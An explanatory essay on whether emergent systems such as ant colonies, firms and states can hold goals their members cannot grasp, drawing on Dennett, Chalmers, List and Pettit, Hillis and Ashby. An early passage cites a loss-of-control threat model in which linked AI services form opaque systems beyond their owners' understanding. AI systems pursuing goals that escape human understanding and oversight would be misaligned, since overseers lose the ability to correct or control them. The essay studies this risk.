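# Can an emergent large-scale system pursue goals its human members cannot understand?

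## What it means for a large system to have a goal its members cannot understand

An emergent system's overall behaviour arises from the interaction of its parts, none of which designed or chose it. Cities, languages and markets are examples. Some emergent systems behave as if they had goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses mathematics as an example: nobody assembled the field, and people arrive at new mathematics in many different ways, but the field as a whole operates as though producing new mathematics were its goal. Mathematicians know that goal, and most of them share it. It is less clear whether a system of people, institutions and machines could pursue a goal that its human members do not understand, or could not understand if they tried.

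Suppose a loan officer at a regional bank reviews applications in an order set by scoring software. The bank sells most of the loans she approves to investment funds. The funds' software buys whatever kind of loan has recently done well, and the bank retrains its own software each quarter on what sold. After ten years, credit has moved out of one kind of town and into another. Whenever a manager or regulator blocks one route for this shift, it continues by another. The loan officer and fund managers never intended it, and neither did the engineers, who only wanted to predict which loans would sell. Each of them could truthfully explain what their own work is for, but none of them would mention the towns.

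People who study the risks of AI are particularly interested in such cases. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) describes a "Standard View" on which the danger comes from one machine that matches human abilities, improves itself and soon far exceeds them. She points to another path, in which separately owned AI services link up with each other and with their users to form systems that nobody planned. The owners of the services may not be able to understand how these systems work. The transition to AI far more capable than humans is usually called takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, while a fast one lasts days or months.

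### Weak and strong emergence

David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, distinguishes two kinds of emergence. A phenomenon is strongly emergent when nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the level below. It is weakly emergent when the truths about it are merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level. Schneider takes the weak notion from Chalmers's 2006 paper, *Strong and weak emergence*, which keeps the distinction.

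His clearest example of weak emergence is the game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules about their neighbours. Small shapes called gliders travel across the grid. A newcomer wouldn't expect gliders from reading the rules, but anyone with enough patience can work out from the rules and the starting position that they will appear.

The question about goals requires only weak emergence. Strong emergence would call for new fundamental laws of nature, and Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of it. He does not put economics in that category, because a being with unlimited powers of calculation and a complete catalogue of the physical facts and the facts about consciousness could deduce the economic facts. But that deduction may be far beyond any person or university department. In an early note that he attached to the 2002 paper, Chalmers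 calls emergence a psychological property, because it depends partly on how hard a given observer finds the deduction.

A system can have emergent properties without having a goal. Chalmers borrows Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer operating system that starts to overload at around 35 users. This threshold is emergent because the number 35 appears nowhere in the design, but nobody would say the system aims at 35.

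A goal here is a fact about what a system does, so a system could have a goal without being conscious.

### What would justify ascribing a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the most permissive answer. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a way of predicting behaviour called the intentional stance. One treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. One can instead predict from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics (the physical stance), or by assuming that it will work as designed (the design stance). But if the intentional stance reliably predicts a large amount of a thing's behaviour, then for Dennett that thing has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it has them.

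Dennett answers the objection that the intentional stance seems to make everything an agent by asking whether the stance gives new predictions. It gives none for a lectern described as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world, since everybody already knew that the lectern would stay put and made up the desire to fit. Where the stance does give new predictions, he thinks it picks out a pattern that really exists. In his example, a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, and Martian physicists can predict every movement of the broker's fingers on the telephone. The physicists would still have missed something if they did not see that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

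The same feature, that one result can be reached in many ways, suggests a stricter test. William James described this feature in 1890, in a passage reproduced in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card forever and never go round it. Romeo, however, will climb a wall built between him and Juliet. With Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed", and the path can vary without limit. The blocked-route test involves closing the way a system now reaches some result and watching whether the system reaches the same result another way. A system-level goal is a result that a system keeps reaching when its current route is blocked, whether or not any member intends it. A member is any person, animal or program whose actions help to make up the system.

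Passing the test is a matter of degree. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) measures two related properties, persistence and plasticity, in bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and in a person following a gradient of heat. Persistence is how much more often than chance an entity moves toward the goal after something has knocked it off course. The more an entity's path lengthens beyond what the extra distance requires when it starts further away, the less plastic it is. Lee and McShea concluded that the two properties are partly independent, and they set no threshold above which a thing counts as having a goal. It therefore makes sense to ask how strongly a firm or a market holds to a result, and against which disturbances.

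Some researchers doubt that any such test finds a fact about the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that one can describe every system with outputs as if it were goal-directed, and that deciding which descriptions are meaningful requires a further commitment from the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. Dennett would accept part of this, since he holds that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but he considers whether it succeeds an objective matter. The objection seems strongest against goals ascribed after the event. An observer who names the result and the route in advance, and then blocks the route, can turn out to be wrong. The objection still holds in part, because the observer chooses which result to look for.

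To say that a group has a goal, one must also say when many agents count as one. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) call a group a collective agent when a model that treats it as a single rational agent predicts what the group does, and still does so after someone intervenes on its members. Any behaviour maximises a utility function whose value never changes, so they count an agent as non-trivial only if it acts differently in at least two circumstances. Their smallest example is a learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor picks actions that the critic will score highly, and the critic tries to predict the true reward accurately. Neither part maximises the reward by itself, but together they behave like a single agent that does.

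In the same paper, Jørgensen and colleagues simulate five countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, that vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is her own country's pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. They lowered the citizens' taste for pollution (*a*) by varying amounts and tried to predict the new outcome by treating each country as a single agent with a utility of the same form. Under median voting the prediction was off by 0.142, against 1.248 for a baseline that assumed nothing had changed. Under a scheme that charges voters for the losses their votes impose on others, the figures were 0.062 and 1.254. When each country let one random citizen decide, treating the country as an agent did worse than the baseline, 5.077 against 4.645. The set-up favours the method, since the countries' utilities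 have the same form as the citizens', and they offer the simulation only as an illustration. But it does illustrate that the rule for combining people's choices can determine whether it is useful to treat the group as one agent. They also prove that, under certain conditions, members who each behave the same way whatever the others do cannot form a non-trivial agent.

A recent definition from IBM Research asks for more than behaviour. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, say that a system has functional agency when it meets three conditions:

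- it generates actions toward some objective, using information from its environment
- it represents how actions relate to outcomes
- when that relation changes, it adapts its behaviour so as to maintain or improve its performance.

The last condition comes close to the blocked-route test. The middle one is harder for an emergent system to meet, because someone has to identify where the representation is. A firm has budgets and forecasts, but a market has no equally obvious candidate. Miehling and colleagues nevertheless think that a system of fairly simple agents can have functional agency as a whole. They treat functional agency as a matter of degree and limit it to freedom over means, so a system can have it toward a goal that it did not set.

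### Goals, side effects and drift

A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer. Lee and McShea call this goal-directed, while Miehling and colleagues exclude the thermostat because it has no model of outcomes and cannot adapt. It ranks near the bottom of the scale on the blocked-route test, because it corrects for the open window but has only one route to the set temperature. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps sending it the same signal. The boiler also dries the air, but this is a side effect, meaning a result that the system regularly produces and does nothing to restore. If someone puts a humidifier in the room, the thermostat will not work against it.

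A river is a harder case because, when it is dammed, the water rises, spills over the lowest point of the rim and still reaches the sea, which looks like taking a second route. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Lee and McShea report Ernest Nagel's answer that the ball has no internal parts that respond to one another and correct a deviation. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) reports that the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that disturbances fail to push it out of the region from which it returns to the same state, but only if the system is far from equilibrium and so needs a continuing flow of energy. This restriction excludes the ball but not obviously a river, which rain keeps feeding, so Nagel's answer is probably more useful here.

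In James's other example, a frog trapped under an upturned jar of water will swim down, away from the air, to get round the rim. Firms do something similar when they lose money for two years to open a new line of business. A river, by contrast, never climbs a ridge to reach a deeper valley on the far side. Its course is drift, meaning that many local pushes add up to movement in one direction and nothing in the system corrects for a shortfall.

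A large firm shows all three. If a tariff closes one of its markets, the firm looks for profit in another or cuts its costs, so profit passes the test. Its lorries clog the road outside the factory, but if the council builds a bypass, the firm does not try to create congestion elsewhere. Its job titles get longer every year, but if somebody froze them, nothing in the firm would act to restore the trend. The loan officer's case is unclear, because credit may have left those towns as water runs down a hillside, through whatever channel was open, in which case finding a new channel each time proves little. A goal would be more plausible if the system accepted temporary losses to get round a new rule.

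### Four grades of not understanding

"Cannot understand" can mean several things, and they differ a good deal in how serious they are.

1. Members are unaware of the goal. Commuters in a city with several bridges switch to whichever bridge was quicker last week, and between them they keep the crossing times roughly equal. Close a bridge and the times even out again over the others. Few drivers have thought about this, and any of them would understand it in a sentence.
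2. Members cannot see the goal from their position but could from records. A nurse on one ward does not see that her hospital keeps its waiting times steady by shifting patients between wards, now by one rule and now by another. A year of admissions data would show her.
3. Members can grasp the goal only as a group of specialists. What an international insurer as a whole is steering toward may depend on its liabilities, its legal duties in thirty countries and its trades in the financial markets. No single actuary, lawyer or trader there could state it, though a dozen of them in a room for a week might.
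4. Members cannot grasp the goal even with help. A sheepdog works every day for a farm that is trying to keep to the terms of a bank loan, and no explanation will get the idea of a loan across to the dog.

Every case below, from ant colonies to a proposed worldwide network of people and machines, falls somewhere on this scale. Members of the same system can also be at different points on it, as the farmer and the dog are.

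The fourth example uses an animal because nobody could describe a human case of that grade without grasping the goal. A goal beyond human grasp would also be hard to detect, because the blocked-route test needs somebody to name the result first, and Lee and McShea's measures start from a goal that the investigator already knows. People might notice only that their attempts to change the system's behaviour kept failing, and a badly designed policy can fail in much the same way. Schneider's remark about opaque systems does not settle which grade applies, because a good team with access to the logs may still understand a system that its owners cannot follow.

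### Goal, mechanism and control

A person can understand what a system is for without knowing how it works. Dennett points out that almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. His Martians, by contrast, know everything about the mechanism but do not see what the broker is trying to do. So the fact that nobody can trace how a large system arrives at its results is not evidence that it has a hidden goal. If it does have one, a complete trace of every step would not necessarily reveal it.

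People can control a system without understanding it. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground", and that people can protect a buried water pump by giving the lightning a better path. The advice works even for people who know nothing about electrical discharge, although lightning has no wants. Similarly, a regulator who banned the resale of loans might stop the movement of credit outright without ever learning where it had been heading. Understanding without control is at least as common. Given ten years of sales records, the loan officer might see exactly where the credit was going and which steps took it there, but have no way to change it from her position.

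## Ant colonies: choices that no ant makes

No ant understands the colony's goals in the way that the sheepdog's farmer understands the bank loan. The queen lays eggs and gives no orders, and the workers respond to what is near them, yet the colony finds food, raises its young and moves to a new nest when the old one breaks. Ant colonies are the clearest known case of a collective aim that the members cannot grasp, and Schneider uses them as an analogy for people inside a worldwide network of AI services.

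### How a colony chooses a nest

Biologists know most about house-hunting in *Temnothorax*, a genus of small ants that nest in rock crevices and hollow acorns. A colony usually has a few hundred workers at most. When something destroys its nest, scouts go out separately to look for another cavity. A scout that finds one walks around inside to assess it, favouring a dark interior and a narrow entrance. If the site is good enough, she goes home and leads another ant to it, which biologists call a tandem run. If it isn't, she is more likely to keep searching. The follower assesses the site by the same rules and may fetch a third ant. Good sites prompt more recruiting than poor ones, so ants build up at them faster.

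The move begins once a site holds enough ants, a number called the quorum. A scout seems to gauge this number by how often she bumps into other ants inside. Once the site reaches the quorum, she stops leading followers on foot and starts carrying nestmates, which is much quicker. The ants carry the brood across too. The colonies in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* took about 68 minutes on average to complete a move.

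The colony picks the better of two sites even if each scout has seen only one of them, so no scout needs to compare the two. In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) modelled scouts that recruit to any site above a certain quality and otherwise keep searching. That rule alone was enough to reproduce the colony's choices.

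### Lone ants and whole colonies

The biologists Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt gave the same choices to isolated ants and to whole colonies to find out whether colonies decide differently from individual ants.

Suppose a tenant cannot decide between a quiet flat far from work and a noisy one close to work. An agent then shows her a decoy, a third flat that is as far away as the quiet one but less quiet. She has no reason to take it, but it makes the quiet flat look better, and she may now prefer that one. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, found that lone ants make this mistake, switching their preference between two nest sites after visiting an unattractive third. Colonies kept the same preference whether or not the decoy was there.

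In the next experiment, ants had to choose between two nests or among eight, and half the nests were unsuitable each time, according to Arizona State University's *New research shows ants share decision-making to lessen 'information overload'*. Lone ants mostly chose well between two. With eight, Science News reported, they picked a good site only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Colonies did equally well with two and with eight. Sasaki and Pratt (2012), in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, traced the difference to how many sites each ant has to assess. An ant in a colony visited only one or two of the eight, while a lone ant had to visit more.

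Decision times also suggest that colonies choose by a different process from lone ants. In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) offered lone ants and colonies a good nest, a poor nest or both. Lone ants took longer to decide when offered both, as one would expect if they were comparing the two, while colonies decided faster. Sasaki and colleagues favour the explanation that support for each site builds up separately and the colony moves to whichever site reaches a threshold first, so adding a second site tends to shorten the decision. Both differences only just reached statistical significance. The choice was an easy one, and lone ants and colonies were about equally accurate, choosing the poor nest in roughly 16 and 18 per cent of trials respectively.

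These experiments also show that a lone ant can compare two nests, contrary to a common belief about ants. A decoy can mislead her because she makes this comparison, but inside a colony she seldom has to. Group choice does not prevent every inconsistency, however. In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (2011), Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues modelled groups in which each member's choice makes others more likely to follow. The best strength for this feedback depended on the number of options, so a group with feedback suited to two options could seem to change its preferences when more appeared.

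### Ants and people in the same maze

A few species of ant carry large loads together, as people do, so a team led by Tabea Dreyer and Ofer Feinerman at the Weizmann Institute in Israel could set both the same problem. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025), ants and people had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The load fits through only after an indirect series of turns, and the most obvious opening move, pushing the long end in first, is wrong.

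The ants were longhorn crazy ants, about 3 millimetres long, which mistook the load for food and tried to haul it home. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the ants worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80, and the people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of 26. The people moved a larger copy of the load, using handles that measured how hard each person pulled. Some groups of people could talk freely. Others had to avoid speaking or gesturing and wore surgical masks and sunglasses, so they could communicate only by pulling.

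Very few lone ants ever got the load through, according to Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, which quotes the paper at length. Groups of about seven eventually succeeded about half the time, and groups of about 80 always did. People working alone solved the puzzle within a dozen attempts about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for groups that could talk and about 17 per cent for silent groups. Adding members therefore helped the ants a great deal, but people did worse in silent groups than alone, and not much better in groups that could talk. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* puts the talking groups at about the level of their average member.

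People still did better than ants on average, and only the best ant groups beat the worst human ones. To explain how 80 ants can solve a puzzle that almost no single ant can, the team built a simulation. In it, an ant that has just gripped the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then tends to pull in whatever direction the load is already moving. In a large group, a few newcomers cannot turn the load, so it keeps going, hits a wall and slides along it until it reaches an opening. The ants' shared direction of pull acts as a short-term memory of where the load was heading, although no ant has to remember it. The institute's announcement describes large groups as acting in a "calculated and strategic manner", which seems overstated for a group that finds the opening by following a wall.

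### Blocking the colony's route

Colonies choosing a nest do well on the blocked-route test. When experimenters destroy the old nest, the colony moves. If they withhold the good site, the colony moves into the poor one, but takes longer. The experimenters choose the sites and define success beforehand, so nobody is reading a goal into the outcome afterwards.

Ants carrying a load together are a closer match to William James's iron filings. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) reports that a group hauling a load straight towards the nest starts to swing from side to side when it meets an obstacle, and the swings help to carry the load round. No model in which every ant knows the way and the load follows their average pull could account for this motion, because the obstacle would hold the load as the card holds the filings.

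Individual ants still contribute some of the skill. Feinerman told CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, that the collective motion alone would get stuck in dead ends, and that single ants who know the way help free the load (*Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*). The colony's second route therefore depends partly on what some ants know about the ground.

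### What an ant understands of the goal

A lone scout can tell a good nest from a poor one, so she has some grasp of what the colony needs. Another habit of longhorn crazy ants shows a clearer difference between the aims of ant and colony. While some haul a large piece of food, others clear small stones from the ground ahead of it.

Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, replaced the stones with coloured beads and pinned the food in place. The ants took beads mainly from the side facing the nest, often about 4 centimetres from the food, and left a fairly clear lane towards home. Clearing is useful because beads slow transport. In a narrow corridor full of beads, the ants needed a median of 182 seconds to get a load through, against 13 seconds when the corridor was empty. The ants also seemed to know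 when clearing was worthwhile. They cleared 259 beads in four trials with a whole piece of food, but only 12 in six trials when the researchers offered the same food as crumbs, which one ant can carry alone.

Scent marks prompted the ants to clear beads, although the behaviour looks like planning. In a trial that the researchers followed ant by ant, only 8 of the 18 ants that cleared beads had touched the food. In 97 per cent of the cases in which an ant cleared her first bead, another ant had left a fresh scent mark close by within the previous two seconds. Ants lay many such marks around food that is too big for one ant to carry, but few around crumbs. When Fonio and colleagues put out tuna oil, which made the ants lay marks heavily although there was nothing to carry, some ants still cleared beads.

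Fonio and colleagues conclude that a single ant has no internal representation of what the clearing is for. The scent marks on the ground can serve as one, because they lie along the load's likely way home and any passing ant can respond to them. They are a plausible candidate for the representation of outcomes that Miehling and colleagues require of an agent. The tuna oil also shows how narrow the group's goal is, since the ants cleared even where a clear path was useless.

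There is direct evidence that ants are unaware of the colony's goal. Putting them at the fourth grade, where members cannot grasp the goal even with help, takes a further inference, because we have no known way to explain a goal to an ant. The inference seems safe, because even in the maze, where an ant could inspect the whole problem, Dreyer and colleagues found that single ants "cannot grasp the global nature of the puzzle". But the goals themselves, such as clearing a path or finding a dry place to live, are simple enough for a small child to understand. Ants fail to understand them because their cognitive abilities are limited, and a goal that was beyond people in the same way would have to be far more complicated.

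### From ants to people

In Arizona State University's *Ants compete, recruit to identify best colony*, Pratt lists division of labour, quorums, positive feedback and communication as features that leaderless ant colonies share with human social systems. These features explain how a group can settle on one option without anybody in charge, but not why it would keep pursuing a goal. Positive feedback also spreads the rumours that cause bank runs, for example, though the depositors have no shared goal.

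In ants, the explanation is natural selection. Most workers do not breed. They increase their reproductive success by caring for their siblings (University of Copenhagen, 2025), so a worker's genes spread only if her colony does well. Colonies whose scouts settled for bad nests would have left fewer descendants, and over many generations this would have tuned the scouts' standards and the size of the quorum. Members also have little to fight over because, as Feinerman points out, the ants in a nest are all sisters with common interests.

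Nobody has found an equally strong process acting on whole societies. Selection needs many competing units that reproduce and pass on their traits. There are only about 200 states, they seldom disappear, and they copy laws and technologies from one another piece by piece. A single worldwide network would have no population of rivals for selection to act on. Societies also learn less from their mistakes. *Decision Rules and Group Rationality* contrasts animal groups, which get quick, clear feedback on choices that affect their survival, with human groups, whose feedback is late and often ambiguous.

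Societies could still get goals in some other way. The actor and the critic in Jørgensen and colleagues' example got theirs from training rather than natural selection. But anyone who says that a society has a goal of its own must identify the process that keeps it working toward that goal, and ant colonies don't show what that process would be.

Unlike ants, people also have theories about the systems they belong to. Employees guess what their managers are planning, voters read polls, and economists model the economy they work in. People can write these theories down, test them against records and pass on corrections. Someone who is unaware of a system's goal may later read about it and change what she does.

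However, people's theory of their group can be wrong. The silent groups in the maze may be a small example. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people in these groups gave up their own opinion and pulled towards the option they expected the others to choose. If they guessed wrong, the whole group could make a move that most of its members would have rejected. An ant cannot make this mistake, because she has no opinion about what the other ants think.

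The maze supports this reply only in part. The participants all knew what the group was trying to do, and their mistakes were about one another's opinions. Groups that could talk did at least as well as people working alone. A wrong theory of an economy could last much longer, because the evidence comes in slowly and an official who is sure what the system is doing has little reason to look for anything else. But people can correct a wrong theory with the help of records and specialists, so those who hold one are at the second or third grade. Showing that people are in the same position as the ants would require showing that the right theory is too complicated for any group of people to work out.

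## Companies and states: decisions that no member holds

Unlike ants, company directors can discuss and vote on what their company should do. Yet a board can approve a project that every director opposes. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this to argue that some organisations are agents in their own right. They define a group agent as an organisation that forms judgements and acts on them in a way that can't be reduced to its members' individual judgements.

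### How a board can approve what every director opposes

Suppose three directors must decide whether to build a factory. They agree that the company should build it only if there is enough demand for the product, the factory can open on time and the company can afford it. Each director doubts a different one of these conditions.

| | Enough demand? | Open on time? | Affordable? | Build the factory? |
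|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

If the chair asks the directors to vote on the factory itself, all three vote against it. But if she has them vote on each condition and lets those results determine the decision, every condition passes two to one and the board approves the factory. The majorities can be larger on a bigger board. If nine directors each doubted a different one of nine conditions, every condition would pass eight to one, and all nine directors would still oppose the factory.

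Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes the same pattern of votes among three worker-owners deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. He credits the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager with finding the problem in courts. A court should hold a defendant liable only if his negligence caused the injury and he owed the victim a duty of care. If one of three judges doubts only the cause, another doubts only the duty and the third accepts both, a majority accepts each point but only one judge thinks the defendant liable.

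Two boards whose directors hold identical views can therefore reach opposite decisions if one votes on the conditions and the other votes on the factory. An outsider who knew every director's opinion would still need to know the voting procedure to predict the decision.

Pettit argues that an organisation with a purpose cannot avoid the problem for long by always voting on the final question, because its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently decide later. Suppose a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on all other spending. A majority may favour increasing that too, even if every member's preferred budget adds up, because different members make up the majority each time. A party that announced all three policies would become a laughing-stock, in Pettit's phrase, so it will usually keep its earlier commitments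 and give up the spending that most of its members want. It could drop an earlier commitment instead, but if it did so every time, nobody would believe its promises.

A group can follow its members' views on every question or keep its own views consistent, but it cannot always do both. In their impossibility theorem, List and Pettit proved that no rule that counts members equally and treats all questions alike can guarantee that the group answers every question consistently, whatever its members believe.

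### What the directors can work out

Pettit thinks that an organisation which keeps its judgements consistent in this way, and acts on them, has beliefs and intentions of its own. The factory board is a counterexample to the philosopher Anthony Quinton's view that when people say a group believes something, they mean only that all or most of its members do. The board judges that the company should build, but none of its directors agrees. Pettit's claim is otherwise modest. The group has no senses or memory of its own, its judgements are simply yes or no, and they usually cover only the narrow field that its purpose concerns. He also does not think the group has a collective consciousness.

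The voting example proves that a group can hold a judgement that none of its members shares. But the members can easily understand that judgement. Any director can work out from the table what the board will decide and why, and she may be able to stop it. Director A expects the factory to open on time, but if she also votes no on the opening date, that condition fails two to one and the board rejects the factory.

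A goal that nobody understood is even further from Pettit's account. In his account, the members openly share the group's purpose, but the group's judgement about how to serve it can differ from their own views. He also holds that the group's judgements get their content from the words members use to express them, so such a group agent could hardly hold a judgement that none of its members could state. A worker on the factory floor might need the minutes to see why the board voted as it did, which is the second grade of not understanding. If the three conditions depended on engineering, finance and planning law, explaining the decision might take specialists in all three fields, which is the third grade.

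The table also doesn't show how often real groups end up in this position. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of Pettit's dilemma and finds no discontinuity between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the theory of such votes bears on how to design institutions, not on whether group minds exist. This finding doesn't change the arithmetic, but it is a reason not to assume that boards and parliaments regularly make decisions that every member opposes.

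### Hillis's claim that companies have goals of their own

The computer scientist and inventor Danny Hillis makes a much bolder claim than Pettit. In *Emergences*, Hillis (2019) describes companies and nation states as hybrids of people and technology that have already developed emergent goals. He thinks a company's emergent goals do not match those of its founders, shareholders, employees or customers, and that none of these people control it. In an earlier essay, *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) put the idea more mildly. He wrote that people design governments and companies to serve them, but do so imperfectly, and that the results have grown beyond our capacity to fully understand or control. He added that we could not feed ourselves without such organisations.

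Natural selection gives ant colonies a process that keeps them working towards a goal. Hillis suggests that software might do this for companies. Employees used to be able to ignore a company policy that seemed senseless or unkind. Now the policy is often built into software, and a clerk may be unable to solve a customer's problem even if she wants to. Hillis thinks this is one reason companies can hold together at sizes that would once have made them fall apart. This is a plausible explanation of how a company keeps doing the same thing even when people inside it would act differently. It explains less well how a company finds another way to reach its goal when the old way stops working, because the software will go on enforcing the old policy, and somebody usually has to notice and write a new one.

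Hillis's main example is the growth of conspiracy-theory groups on Facebook. He says that neither Mark Zuckerberg nor anyone else at the company decided to encourage them, and that they emerged from the business model. This example shows emergence but no obvious goal. If somebody removed the groups and people spent just as long on the site, there is no reason to think the company would try to bring them back. The groups look like a side effect, as dry air is when a thermostat keeps a room warm.

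Lobbying is a better case. Hillis points out that a large company can follow the details of bills going through Congress in a way that no single citizen can. When a proposed law threatens its income, the company can try to change the law, and the income pays for more lobbyists and computers. This passes the blocked-route test, but the goal is income, which people at the company understand.

Hillis also suggests that a company's emergent goals lead it to treat its shareholders' attempts at influence as noise. That would be strong evidence if somebody had named the goal beforehand and then watched the company bypass its owners to reach it, but he gives no such case. He suggests that people might have missed one because they expect artificial intelligence to resemble a human being.

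### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Hillis's argument that individuals cannot control large organisations relies on a law from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, set out the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He described regulation as a game between two players who use a table of outcomes. The first player, who represents a disturbance, picks a row. The second, who represents the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome, which the second player tries to keep the same whichever row the first player picks.

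Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column. A regulator who always gave the same response would then get a different outcome for every disturbance. To hold the outcome steady, she has to move to a new column at each row. Once she has used all the columns, the next row forces her to accept a new outcome. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, she can never have fewer than *r*/*c* outcomes. Ashby called the number of different possibilities "variety" and measured it by its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

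*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

For example, if there are 64 possible disturbances and 4 responses, the logarithms to base 2 are 6 and 2. The variety of outcomes is then at least 6 − 2 = 4, which means at least 16 different outcomes. The regulator can lower that minimum only by having more responses.

Ashby applied the law to dictators. He wrote that, according to the law, Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly said he had total control. Ashby left this claim for future testing. Hillis makes the same point about the head of Google, and says heads of state are constantly frustrated that people imagine a head of state can solve a problem alone.

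But Hillis states the law too strongly. He says that a controller must have as many states as the thing it controls, which would mean that no person could control a large company. Ashby's own book has a table in which four responses can hold one outcome steady against five disturbances, because that outcome appears more than once in a column. In the same table, the regulator can hold a second outcome only some of the time and can never hold a third. Whether control is possible therefore depends on what the regulator is trying to achieve.

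Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, adds a term *K* for buffering, which is whatever absorbs disturbances without any action by the regulator:

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses) − *K*

Heylighen and Joslyn say that the stronger version, which leaves out *K*, does not hold in general. A bacterium has only two actions, raising or lowering the rate of its random movements, yet these are normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment.

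A regulator may also need to keep only one coarse variable within limits. A bank can get into trouble in thousands of ways, but a supervisor who only wants its capital to stay above a certain level does not need a separate response to each. She can stop the bank paying dividends, make it raise money or close it down. Ashby, too, required only that the outcome stay within an acceptable range. He thought large systems were usually hard to regulate because of the variety of the disturbances, rather than size in itself, and this variety often turned out to be smaller than it looked. Over a year, a heated water bath might undergo 400 disturbances, each belonging to one of three kinds. These could occur in 3⁴⁰⁰ different orders, but three responses, used repeatedly, deal with all of them.

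Some critics doubt that the law settles anything about real systems. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it a limited tautology and warns that engineers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss ways of designing an effective controller. Ashby had already accepted part of this criticism, writing that the law owes nothing to experiment and only describes which arrangements of a table are possible. To show that nobody can control a given company, one would have to find out what its table looks like and count every response available to its regulators. A single citizen has few responses, but a government has inspectors, courts and tax officials, and it can hire more.

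People may understand a system even where the law rules out their controlling it. A shareholder may know exactly what a company is trying to do but have only one vote a year to oppose it. Heylighen and Joslyn read the law more broadly, as a limit on what a system can model as well as on what it can control. On that reading, no one person could hold a complete model of a large company. Hillis may mean this when he says that industrialisation created a system for communicating symbols and policies that no human mind could follow. But someone can know a company's goal without following its messages, just as, in Dennett's example, someone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening it.

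### Familiar aims and rising welfare

Hillis presented his claim to a group of scientists and writers, and one of them asked what the emergent goals of companies were and how they had changed. The political scientist Robert Axelrod answered that a small firm such as a restaurant has two goals, to make money for its owners and to survive. As a company grows, it also tries to control its surroundings, for example by influencing regulation, advertising to its customers and taking over its rivals. Hillis's own description was just as easy to understand. He said these organisations will use their power to get all the attention, dollars or votes they can.

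Anyone who works for a company can understand these aims. A company might conceivably be pursuing another goal that is much harder to describe, but none of the speakers named an example. States are a less clear case, because a government has many purposes and its ministries often work against one another. That could make a state's overall direction harder to see from inside, but it also makes a single goal less likely.

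The psychologist Alison Gopnik raised a different objection. Companies and modern states developed with industrialisation, she said, and since then people have on average become healthier and better able to achieve their own goals. She saw no reason in principle why the goals of companies and states must conflict with those of individuals. The physicist Seth Lloyd replied that life expectancy, nutrition and height fell in England between 1730 and 1850, as people left the countryside to work ninety hours a week in factories. Both could be right, since Gopnik was describing the whole period since industrialisation and Lloyd its first century.

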